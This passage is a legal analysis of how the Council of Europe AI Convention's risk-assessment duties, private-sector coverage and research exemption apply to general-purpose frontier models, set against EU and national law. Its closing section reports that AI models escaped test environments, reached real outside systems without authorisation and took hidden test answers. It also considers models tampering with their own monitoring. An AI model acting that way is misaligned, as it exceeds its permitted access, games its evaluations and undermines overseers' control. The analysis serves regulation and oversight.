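The third paragraph requires measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are adequately addressed. Those measures should also ensure that people record these impacts and use the records in later risk assessments. Stoyanova points out that Article 16 switches between "risks", "adverse impacts" and "actual and potential impacts" without explaining how they differ. This could matter for catastrophic risk, because a government might argue that an adverse impact is one that has already happened, so the third paragraph doesn't cover an epidemic that hasn't begun. The first paragraph's reference to potential impacts is a good answer to that argument.

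### A model without an intended use

Of the treaty's provisions, requirement (a) most clearly reflects the products its drafters had in mind. An assessor can identify the people at risk, the rights concerned and the kind of error to look for from the hiring tool's intended use, and that is almost everything needed to begin. The Explanatory Report lists uses in which someone has given a system a particular task, including staff recruitment, welfare benefits, credit decisions, criminal justice, border control and targeted advertising.

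Nobody has assigned the new model a specific use. Its developer could describe the intended use as "general assistance", but an assessor would learn nothing about viruses from that phrase. If the developer instead listed the uses it expects, such as programming and translation, the assessor could check the quality of the code and translations thoroughly and still miss the capability that matters. According to Schwab and colleagues, a model's capabilities exist once a developer has trained it and pass to every system built on it, and no single application reveals them.

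Suppose the company behind the hiring tool rebuilds it on the new model, and 50 other companies use the same model to build products for customer service, schoolwork and accounting. Each could assess its own product conscientiously. The hiring company would look for discrimination and the accounting company for false figures, but none of the companies would have a reason to test for help with pathogens, since their customers do not want it. All 51 assessments would therefore miss a danger that every product inherited from the model. Only the developer, or someone with comparable access, could sensibly assess that danger, and the assessment would have to start with the model's capabilities.

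The word "intended" is another problem. Developers do not intend their models to help terrorists, and usually prohibit this in their terms of service. No one intends an agent to resist being switched off, either. An assessment limited to intended use would therefore exclude the two gravest dangers, and a developer could shorten it further by describing the model's purpose more narrowly.

However, Article 16 allows assessors to look beyond intended use. A Party must "take due account" of it together with "context", and the context of a widely available model includes people who will try to misuse it. The commentary also tells Parties to consider power imbalances and effects on society, neither of which a vendor would list as an intended use. On the better reading, intended use is one factor in the assessment and does not limit its scope. But it can still shape assessments in practice. A ministry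 that turns the seven requirements into a form will probably put "intended use" near the top, and the developer of a general-purpose model will have little to enter there.

### Weighing probability against severity

Requirement (b) at least allows an assessor to consider catastrophe, because it covers severity as well as probability. In paragraph 108, the drafters add duration and reversibility, although neither word appears in the treaty text. These additions help here because an employer can reopen an unfair rejection and a court can award compensation, but nobody can reverse a death or, perhaps, regain lost control of an AI system.

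The treaty doesn't explain how to combine these factors. Take some invented numbers. The hiring tool is almost certain to reject 10,000 applicants unfairly. The new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people. A simple way to compare them is to multiply the probability of each harm by the number of people affected:

- Hiring tool: about 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 unfair rejections.
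- New model: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths.

The two results are in different units, so comparing them requires a judgment about how bad a death is relative to an unfair rejection. Most people would probably accept that a death is more than 100 times as bad, in which case the model poses the greater risk. But the answer also depends on a probability that no one can measure. If it were 1 in a million, there would be one expected death, and the model would pose the greater risk only if a death were more than 10,000 times as bad as a rejection. If it were 1 in 100, there would be 10,000 expected deaths, and the model would pose the greater risk if a death were even slightly worse than a rejection.

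A Party could also assess risk without multiplying severity by probability. It might ignore any harm with a probability below 1 in 1,000, as a regulator with a small staff could be tempted to do, and then only the hiring tool would need attention. Or it might rank systems by their worst plausible outcome, and then the model would come first even if the chance of disaster were far smaller. Each of these methods takes some account of severity and probability, and Article 16 does not indicate which one the treaty requires.

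The commentary also allows an assessment to include "projected benefits for society as a whole". If the developer predicted that its model would speed up drug research and save 200 lives, a government could subtract the 100 expected deaths from the lives saved and conclude that the model was safe enough. The forecast would come from the company with the most to gain, and the people at risk would have had no say. Neither the treaty nor the commentary prohibits this, and paragraph 17 leaves each Party to balance the competing interests, taking into account its "national agenda for artificial intelligence".

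So the formula can cover catastrophic risk but gives no rule for weighing it. It still has some legal value, because a Party that never considered severe but improbable harms would have trouble showing that it had taken due account of severity. It would be much harder to challenge a Party that considered those harms and decided to do very little.

### The moratorium clause

Article 16(4), an obvious place to look for a power to halt dangerous development, only requires a Party to "assess the need" for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure. Stoyanova describes this as a procedural obligation, which means that the Party has to consider such measures but does not have to ban anything. Even this duty arises only where the Party regards a use as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and paragraph 111 of the commentary leaves that judgment to the Party.

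The clause also covers "certain uses" of AI systems. This works for the hiring tool. A Party could prohibit employers from ranking applicants by facial expression while still letting them rank by qualifications. It could likewise prohibit people from using the new model to design pathogens, but the model would still be able to design them, and a further offence is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

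The clause probably could not justify a pause in training, on the ordinary meaning of the words, because a developer that is still training a system is making it and not yet using it. A pause on release is easier to defend. Offering the model to the public is arguably a use, or at least the step that makes the dangerous uses possible, and a Party could suspend it until the developer had better safeguards. The commentary fits this kind of measure fairly well. Under the commentary, Parties should reserve moratoria and bans for unacceptable risks, consider other ways to reduce the risk, consult the public, and review the measure so that they can lift it once the risk has fallen. Many proposals for pausing AI similarly include one condition for starting the pause and another for ending it.

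The first draft, of June 2022, went further than the final text. Stoyanova reports that it had different rules for "significant" and "unacceptable" levels of risk. Unacceptable risk would have led to a full or partial ban if no other measure could mitigate it, and some systems would have been banned directly. National authorities would also have had a supervision procedure that could end in a ban. The next draft, early in 2023, contained neither the risk levels nor that procedure. Because the negotiations were confidential, outsiders cannot establish why. Still, it is difficult to argue that the final clause contains an implicit duty to stop, since the negotiators removed such a duty from the first draft.

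A Party can still go beyond Article 16 because, under Article 22, nothing in the Convention limits its freedom to grant wider protection. A government could therefore cap capabilities or suspend large training runs without breaching the treaty, although the treaty does not require it to do either.

### What a safety obligation would contain

Article 16 sets no capability threshold, meaning a point at which a model's abilities trigger stricter duties. It imposes no duty to stop and sets no deadlines for assessing a new model or acting on a discovered danger. The time limits elsewhere in the Convention concern institutions, such as the 12 months the Conference of the Parties has to adopt its rules of procedure. Article 16 also sets no common test, so two Parties could examine the same model in different ways, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply.

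The risk management that some researchers propose for frontier developers shows the alternative most clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use a scheme that draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance as their benchmark. A company first states its risk tolerance, which is the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given severity. It then chooses measurable signs of danger and pairs each with a required level of protection. For instance, if tests show that a new model helps novices to grow a virus, its safeguards must resist a certain kind of attack. If the company can't provide that protection, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

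This scheme would settle the calculation that Article 16 leaves open. A company that accepted at most a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths would have to act on a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that many, even though the hiring tool harms more people. The limit might be wrong, but outsiders could see and dispute it.

Developers have not filled the gap themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many left themselves discretion over important decisions, including whether to pause, by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The second phrase also appears in Article 16. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, so a careful developer with a vague document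 would score badly. But a regulator needs clear commitments to hold a company to them. The researchers calculated that a company that combined its competitors' best practices would reach 54%, so much of the vagueness is avoidable.

The Council of Europe's assessment method, HUDERIA, does not provide a common test. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and the committee that negotiated the Convention adopted the method in November 2024. The Council of Europe (2024) describes it as stand-alone guidance that is not mandatory, has no legal effect and is not meant to help interpret the Convention. In a later version, the Council of Europe offers it to Parties as a reference that they may use or adapt "wholly or in part". The announcement in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* uses an AI system for hiring as its example. A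 Party that adopted the method in full would have a structured way to examine that system, but it would still have to decide for itself when a general-purpose model had become too dangerous to release.

Some national rules show that the missing elements can be put into law. South Korea identifies the models subject to its strictest duties partly by a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU sets a lower threshold for its own rules. Brazil's courts must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Schwab and colleagues found the South Korean and Brazilian rules in their survey of national law, but they also found that such rules are unusual.

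### What national laws contain

Existing national law matters a great deal under the Convention, because a Party may comply by maintaining the measures it already has. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU. They left out the United States and China because they covered only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as they defined the term. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and coded them provision by provision on four subjects: the assessment of large-scale risks, the evaluation of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and the reporting of serious incidents. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

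Schwab and colleagues included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or one of its recognised types, or contained provisions on risks specific to such AI. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks. The Convention did not qualify. They note that its definition covers AI systems in general, that its text mentions neither of the two risks, and that Article 16 concerns AI systems broadly, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. They conclude that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the Convention took on no obligation directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

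The finding describes the text correctly, but the researchers looked only for rules that deliberately target general-purpose AI. They excluded general definitions of AI, even where these would incidentally cover such models. A similar search for rules directed at poisoning would leave out a law against murder, even though that law covers poisoning. The mapping therefore does not show that the Convention's general duties exclude general-purpose models.

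The national results are more troubling for the Convention's defenders. Of the 382 relevant provisions the team found, 85 (22 percent) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of these, and ten jurisdictions had none, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland, which have signed the Convention. The United Kingdom had twelve binding provisions, all in statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. If the UK ratified the Convention and kept its current law, the developer of the new model would have no new duty to examine it.

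The prohibitions show the same preference for regulating conduct. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on what people do with AI, 24 on what a system can do and 13 on harmful results. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. Many of the capability prohibitions come from guidance in the United Arab Emirates, such as ethical principles against systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. No prohibition defined a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

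The imbalance has a practical reason. Legislators are used to regulating what people do, and police and courts are used to dealing with people who break those rules. They can punish a person who makes a weapon without agreeing on a test for a model's virology skills. But the authorities can enforce a rule on use only after somebody has misused the system or caused harm, whereas they could test a capability before release. For the hiring tool, late enforcement is bad but tolerable, because the applicants can still be compensated.

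These figures count provisions, so they measure how much governments have written, not how well the rules work. Schwab and colleagues also warn that their sample was not random. They based their framework partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well, and they left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on dangerous capabilities. Still, the shortage of binding duties on model developers is too large for these problems to explain. The team found only two binding evaluation provisions that applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

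### The case for a wider reading

A lawyer can still credibly argue that Article 16 already obliges Parties to have general-purpose models examined. Under requirement (d), risk management must apply repeatedly "throughout the activities within the lifecycle", and those activities include building and testing models. While a general-purpose model is being built, there may be no particular use to assess, so the only identifiable risks come from the model's capabilities. If "intended use" confined the assessment to specific applications, requirement (d) would have almost no effect on these models during development.

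The ordinary rules of treaty interpretation support this kind of argument. As Stoyanova explains, interpreters read a treaty's terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose, and the Convention's stated purpose is to make activities throughout the lifecycle "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would be odd to pursue that purpose by examining 51 products and ignoring the model inside them. According to the commentary, assessment at the beginning of the lifecycle is a "critical" first step, which suggests that waiting to assess the products is not enough.

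The Convention's lack of risk categories may even help. Stoyanova argues that its abstract duties are not necessarily weaker than the more detailed ones in the EU's AI Act. The Act treats certain uses as high-risk, but a system can escape that category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and lawyers can dispute what that means. The Convention needs no such exemption because it has no high-risk category. Her argument concerns systems such as software for asylum decisions, but one can extend it to the new model, which would not appear on any list of dangerous uses because it has no use yet.

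Supporters of the narrower reading could reply that paragraph 15 mentions model building as part of developing AI systems, next to adapting existing models "for specific tasks". They could argue that the drafters had in mind an ordinary product with a model as one of its parts, and that a Party has examined the model sufficiently when it has examined the product. The drafters may well have imagined this, but they also chose the lifecycle language to cover risks they could not foresee, so their examples are a weak reason for limiting that language.

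The wider reading is therefore better on coverage. A Party should have measures that examine general-purpose models before release, and an assessment that considers only the uses named by the developer is hard to reconcile with Article 16 as a whole. But the wider reading leaves open which dangerous capabilities to test for, how much help with a virus is too much, and what to do with a model that fails. A Party that required developers to write a serious assessment, then allowed them to release the model anyway, might still have complied.

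Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done to apply the Convention to public bodies and to address risks from private ones, and these reports should show how it reads Article 16. A government that reports only on recruitment, credit and welfare software will have treated the article as a rule about uses, while one that also reports on tests of general-purpose models before release will have accepted that it covers the models too.

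## Which developers the treaty reaches

Almost all frontier models come from private companies. Article 16 may well cover the training and testing of such models, but the Convention lets each Party decide whether to apply that article to companies that are not acting for a public authority. A Party's decision also matters little unless its government has some power over the developer. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, and neither country has ratified the Convention.

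### Contractors and independent companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, public authorities include every level of government, from municipalities to supranational bodies, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when, for example, it works under a contract with the authority or provides a public service.

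A state laboratory that trained its own frontier model would therefore have to meet the Party's rules under the entire Convention. A company that ran a benefits chatbot for a ministry would have to meet them too, but only for the chatbot. The contract probably wouldn't extend to the training of the underlying model. Model building is part of the lifecycle, but the company built this model for its own business, perhaps a year before the ministry became a customer, and no authority had asked it to. The ministry could still influence the training by refusing to buy from developers that do not hand over their safety tests, which would work on a developer that needs government contracts.

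Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors. A Party must "address" the risks and impacts of their activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose, and it must declare how it will do so. It can apply Chapters II to VI to these actors, which contain nearly all the substance of the treaty, including the human-rights duty in Article 4, the principles, the remedies and Article 16. Or it can take "other appropriate measures", which, under paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation. The drafters settled on this choice as a compromise after the United States and some of its allies resisted a treaty that would bind companies as strictly as governments.

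A Party that takes the second option must still act, because the drafters wrote that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it. A testing agreement with the country's developers would probably be enough, but a ministerial speech about dangerous AI would not. A government might also cite the safety frameworks developers have already published as its voluntary measures. Those frameworks would be a poor guarantee, since Stelling and colleagues gave them a median score of 18%.

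The second option is also limited because a Party carrying out Article 3(1)(b) may not derogate from or restrict its international human-rights obligations. So a Party that declines to apply Article 4 to private developers must still regulate them if the right to life already requires it. In Europe, applicants could rely on that right before the European Court of Human Rights, whatever their government had declared. The declaration matters more in Canada or Japan, where no regional human-rights court supervises the government.

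Parties can amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approach as they learned to regulate the private sector, which suggests that the drafters hoped these governments would apply the treaty more fully over time. But nothing in the text prevents a Party from later applying it less fully.

### What Norway, Ukraine and the EU declared

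In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations on private actors from two signatories and the EU. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs. Bosnia and Herzegovina made no declaration when it signed, so it had to choose its approach to private actors when it ratified at the end of October.

| Declaration | Date | Approach to private actors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
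| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | Signed only |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures | Signed only |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act | Ratified |

Norway's declaration is the simplest and broadest. In one sentence, the government undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without specifying which activities. If Norway ratifies on these terms, a company that trains a frontier model in a Norwegian data centre will have to follow whatever rules Norway adopts under Article 16, even before it has a product to sell.

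Ukraine promised other appropriate measures in its declaration but did not name any. The drafters required declarations for the sake of "legal certainty and transparency", but this one provides little of either, because another government could not tell from it whether Ukraine plans a law or a code of conduct. Ukraine can replace the declaration with a more specific one when it ratifies the treaty.

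The EU chose Norway's option but worded it more narrowly. It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. This wording covers the later part of the lifecycle but omits training and testing, so it would not clearly cover a developer that trained a model in France and sold it only in Asia. The EU must still address the risks of such training, because Article 3(1)(b) covers private activities throughout the lifecycle and a declaration only specifies how a Party will carry out that duty.

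### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's declaration nevertheless leads to much firmer rules than any in the Convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which began the ratification procedure, provided that the EU would carry out the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, with the Commission monitoring the result. One chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk".

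The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely through the products built on them and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because fundamental rights are only one item on this list, the Commission can ask a developer about engineered pathogens without first showing that an epidemic would violate anyone's rights. The Convention requires this link to rights, and establishing it takes a long argument about the right to life.

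The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A common estimate of training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and tokens are the fragments of text that it learns from. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Half as many parameters would give 9 × 10^24, just below it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. It needs this power because compute measures only the size of a training run, and a small model trained mainly on virology data could be more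 dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

Article 55 of the Act sets out what the developer of such a model must do:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

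The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way. Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also report any serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of its developer's computers, within five days of learning of it.

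The Code supplies much of what Article 16 lacks, including a trigger for stricter duties, named dangers, deadlines and a reason to stop. Its main weakness is that each company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still applies to both companies.

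The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

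### Whether the treaty gains from EU law

Arguably, these rules have become part of what the EU owes under the Convention. The EU has told the other Parties that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act, and it must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it does so. If it repealed the rules on general-purpose models, other governments could ask what had replaced them. Treaties the EU concludes also bind its institutions and take precedence over its ordinary legislation, so the EU could not lawfully legislate against the Convention.

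If the EU raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, fewer models would fall under Article 55. The other Parties would have to measure the new law against the treaty's Chapters II to VI, which contain no threshold and no list of dangers. They might complain that the EU no longer took due account of severity, and the EU could answer that it still required some examination of risk and had weighed the interests differently. A company or a citizen would have no stronger a case in the EU's own courts. Since the *Intertanko* judgment of 2008, on pollution from ships, the EU's Court of Justice has reviewed EU laws against a treaty only where the treaty's provisions are unconditional and sufficiently precise. The treaty's Article 16 fails both conditions because it qualifies its requirements with "where appropriate" and "due account".

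The Commission did not present the Convention as a source of new duties either, writing that the AI Act already covers the treaty's principles and obligations "to a large extent". To explain how the two fit together, it discussed the Act's prohibitions and rules for high-risk uses but did not rely on the chapter about general-purpose models. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the treaty as a global baseline and the EU's own law as setting a higher standard.

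The Convention also hasn't kept the EU from reconsidering the AI Act. In November 2025, five months after proposing ratification, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Those rules cover software for hiring, credit and border control, which are the uses the Convention's drafters had in mind. If the Commission saw no conflict between that delay and the Convention, it is unlikely to see one in changing the rules for frontier models.

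So the treaty mostly refers to law that the EU may change on its own, and a frontier developer has the same duties in the EU as it would without the Convention. The declaration may still help governments elsewhere that want to copy Article 55. They could cite the EU as proof that such rules are a legitimate way of carrying out the Convention, and opponents would find it harder to call them alien to a human-rights treaty.

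### The United States and China

The United States signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, "under the previous Administration", as a peer noted in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025). It has not withdrawn its signature or ratified the treaty. A signatory must avoid defeating a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is very weak, and a US government that left its developers unregulated would not breach it.

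The current US administration has shown little interest in going further. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI. In a Lords debate on 23 June 2026, recorded in Hansard, Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe said the Americans preferred world leadership to international regulation, and Lord Markham mentioned recent US restrictions on foreign nationals' access to certain advanced models. The US government is evidently prepared to control frontier models when it sees a national interest, but it objects to other countries having a say in the rules.

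US ratification under a later president would not necessarily change much. The United States could declare that it would take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the drafters' commentary, could include voluntary agreements with its developers. It would then have to report on those measures to the Conference of the Parties and share relevant information about risks. This would be of some use to governments that now depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

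China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join only by invitation once the treaty is in force. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed its own alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. An invitation to join a treaty on democracy and the rule of law, under an organisation of European democracies, would be awkward for both sides.

The Council of Europe can also approach companies directly. It announced a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). Such an agreement may give the organisation access to people and expertise. It does not make Microsoft answerable under the Convention, because only states and the EU can become Parties.

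### The United Kingdom

Among the signatories that have not ratified, the United Kingdom matters most for frontier models after the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models work there. If the UK ratified, it would have to address the risks of those teams' work, including training models.

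Ministers have never said when that will happen. In Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones asked for a date on 3 February, and the minister, Lord Leong, responded by listing international bodies that the UK works with. Three weeks later, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the Convention into effect but said the work required was extensive. Whether the UK would extend the treaty's duties to the whole private sector was "still an open question". In June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra again gave no date, but she praised the Convention as flexible and compatible with the UK's approach of leaving AI to each sector's existing regulators.

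The government had read Article 3(1)(b) narrowly from the start. In October 2024, the science minister, Lord Vallance, described it as "an obligation to consider" how to take private-sector activities into account (Hansard, 2024). On that reading, a government could consider the matter and then do nothing, whereas the drafters read the article as requiring a Party to adopt or maintain measures.

Narayan's evidence also shows what the UK could report to the Conference of the Parties if it ratified without new laws. He said that UK regulators mostly check compliance after a product's release, and he pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory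 power. Voluntary testing might well count as an appropriate measure under paragraph 29. It is better than nothing, and probably better than much regulation that exists only on paper, but it continues only as long as the companies agree to it.

In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's human-rights committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, the committee wants the Bill to give full effect to the Convention and to prohibit the development and provision of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems with "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee justified the proposed ban by citing the "very serious human rights risks" involved.

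The proposed ban is the clearest sign so far that people who start from human rights can arrive at a rule about loss of control. It is evidence of what a Party might choose to do under the Convention, but much weaker evidence of what the Convention requires, since the text doesn't oblige anyone to ban anything. The ban is also a small part of a report that concentrates on discrimination, privacy and remedies. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for a response has since passed without any commitments.

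A second committee, concerned with safety and economic growth, reached a similar conclusion. In its table of gaps in UK law, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models, controls on training and internal deployment, safety evidence before release, incident reporting and a power to stop. Article 16 omits almost the same set of measures.

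On 6 December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a British law could restrict access to technology from overseas. Constantin (2026) quotes his description of such a law in the headline *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

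The argument has some force for a country that buys most of its models abroad. But if one country cannot act alone, the natural remedy is a treaty under which many countries act together, and the UK has left one unratified for more than two years. The government has also been less consistent than Reynolds's remarks suggest. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for a cyber-security bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. Perhaps ministers want a power they can hold in reserve, without a duty to use it.

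### A model trained in one country and sold in another

Suppose a Californian company trains a frontier model in Texas and sells access to it over the internet in a Party with five million inhabitants. Although training is part of the lifecycle, the Convention does not oblige the Party to regulate training in Texas, which is outside its jurisdiction. But the company supplies and operates the model for customers in the Party's territory, so the Party must address the risks from those activities.

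The Party's duties regarding the company depend on its declaration. If the Party made a declaration like Norway's, it must apply Article 16 to the company, although it could accept tests that the company had already carried out in California. If its declaration is like Ukraine's, it could instead ask the company for a voluntary commitment and publish guidance for local businesses. Under either declaration, the Party must report to the Conference of the Parties, and the whole Convention would apply if a ministry used the model to decide on benefits.

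The Party may do much more than this, because Article 22 allows wider protection and a state may set conditions for selling in its territory. It could require test results, access for its own evaluators and prompt reports of incidents, and block the service if the company refused. The EU already does something similar, and it requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. But no Party could send inspectors to Texas without American consent, or order the company to stop training.

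The company could respond by leaving the market. Reynolds's warning is realistic for a market of five million people, where the cost of meeting special rules might exceed the profits. It is less realistic for the EU, which has about 450 million people. Small Parties would have a better chance of keeping the company if they adopted the same conditions together, or if they accepted the documents the company had already prepared for the Commission.

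For ordinary harms, blocking the service solves most of the problem. If a vendor withdraws a discriminatory hiring tool, the tool can no longer harm local applicants. But a model that poses catastrophic risks can endanger a Party's people even if they cannot buy it. A customer in Ohio could use it to start an epidemic, and borders would not contain an agent that escaped in Texas. Conditions on sale protect against these dangers only if they change what the developer does at home. They sometimes will, since a company that finds a dangerous capability while preparing for the EU market will probably add safeguards to the version it sells everywhere. But it could also release the model first in the United States, or keep its most capable model off the foreign market.

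The Party has even less influence if the company publishes the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. Residents can then download the model without buying anything, and the Party has no service to block and no way to recall the copies. The Party could still regulate local businesses that build products on the model, and it could penalise the company if it had staff or assets in the country.

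## Loss of control and the exemption for research

An AI agent could escape its developer's control before any customer has access to it, while the developer is still training or testing it or using it for its own work. Article 3(3) of the Convention exempts much of that period as research. The exemption therefore matters more for loss of control than for the other dangers of frontier models, such as helping a terrorist make a weapon, which requires that the terrorist can get access to the model.

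### How control can fail before release

Besides training a model to predict text, developers now have it attempt many tasks, such as repairing software, and adjust its parameters according to how well it does. The model runs programs and uses tools at this stage, so a gap in its isolation could pose a risk long before the company has a finished product. Testing can be even riskier, because testers who want to find out whether a model can break into computers give it tools and a target, and may switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter.

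Control could also fail during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model inside the company before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. Engineers may let the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A model that had acquired an unintended goal in training would then be working on the same computers that train the next model, perhaps with access to its own monitoring software. Any harmful change it made could be hard to find among thousands of useful ones. This scenario is hypothetical, but models have already escaped during tests.

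In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The Next Web reported that two models, including the company's flagship, Sol, entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to their own test. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, in each of which a Claude model had reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

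The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

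OpenAI and Anthropic reported unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, a harm far short of an AI system that nobody can stop. But the incidents show that a test environment can fail without the testers noticing, which matters because the research exemption depends partly on how safely people conduct their tests.

### What Article 3(3) exempts

Under Article 3(3), the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not apply to "research and development activities" on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The word "development" extends the exemption to commercial engineering as well as science. Half of the lifecycle activities the drafters listed normally take place before release, so the exemption removes much of the coverage that the word "lifecycle" added.

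The exemption ends when somebody makes the system available for use, but the text doesn't specify to whom. Paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report groups "supply" and making a system available as one activity, which suggests handing it over to somebody else. But in ordinary English, a company that gives its staff a new tool has also made it available for use. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Convention does not mention a market here.

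"Testing or similar activities" lose the exemption if developers conduct them "in such a way" that the work could potentially harm human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Read literally, the "and" would require a threat to all three at once. The drafters evidently didn't mean this, since they wrote "or" for the same idea in paragraph 25.

On a narrow reading, the exception depends on how people conduct the test. A company loses the exemption if it tests a medical chatbot on real patients, but not if the patients are invented. On a broad reading, the exception depends on what the system could do, so testing a model that might be able to escape would always count as a potential interference with rights, whatever precautions the testers took.

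The words "in such a way" favour the narrow reading. The drafters weakened that argument a little in paragraph 33, where they omitted those words and wrote that the testing must "not pose a potential for interference". They also made the whole exemption depend on this condition, so one dangerous test could bring an entire research project back under the Convention, including the training that came before the test.

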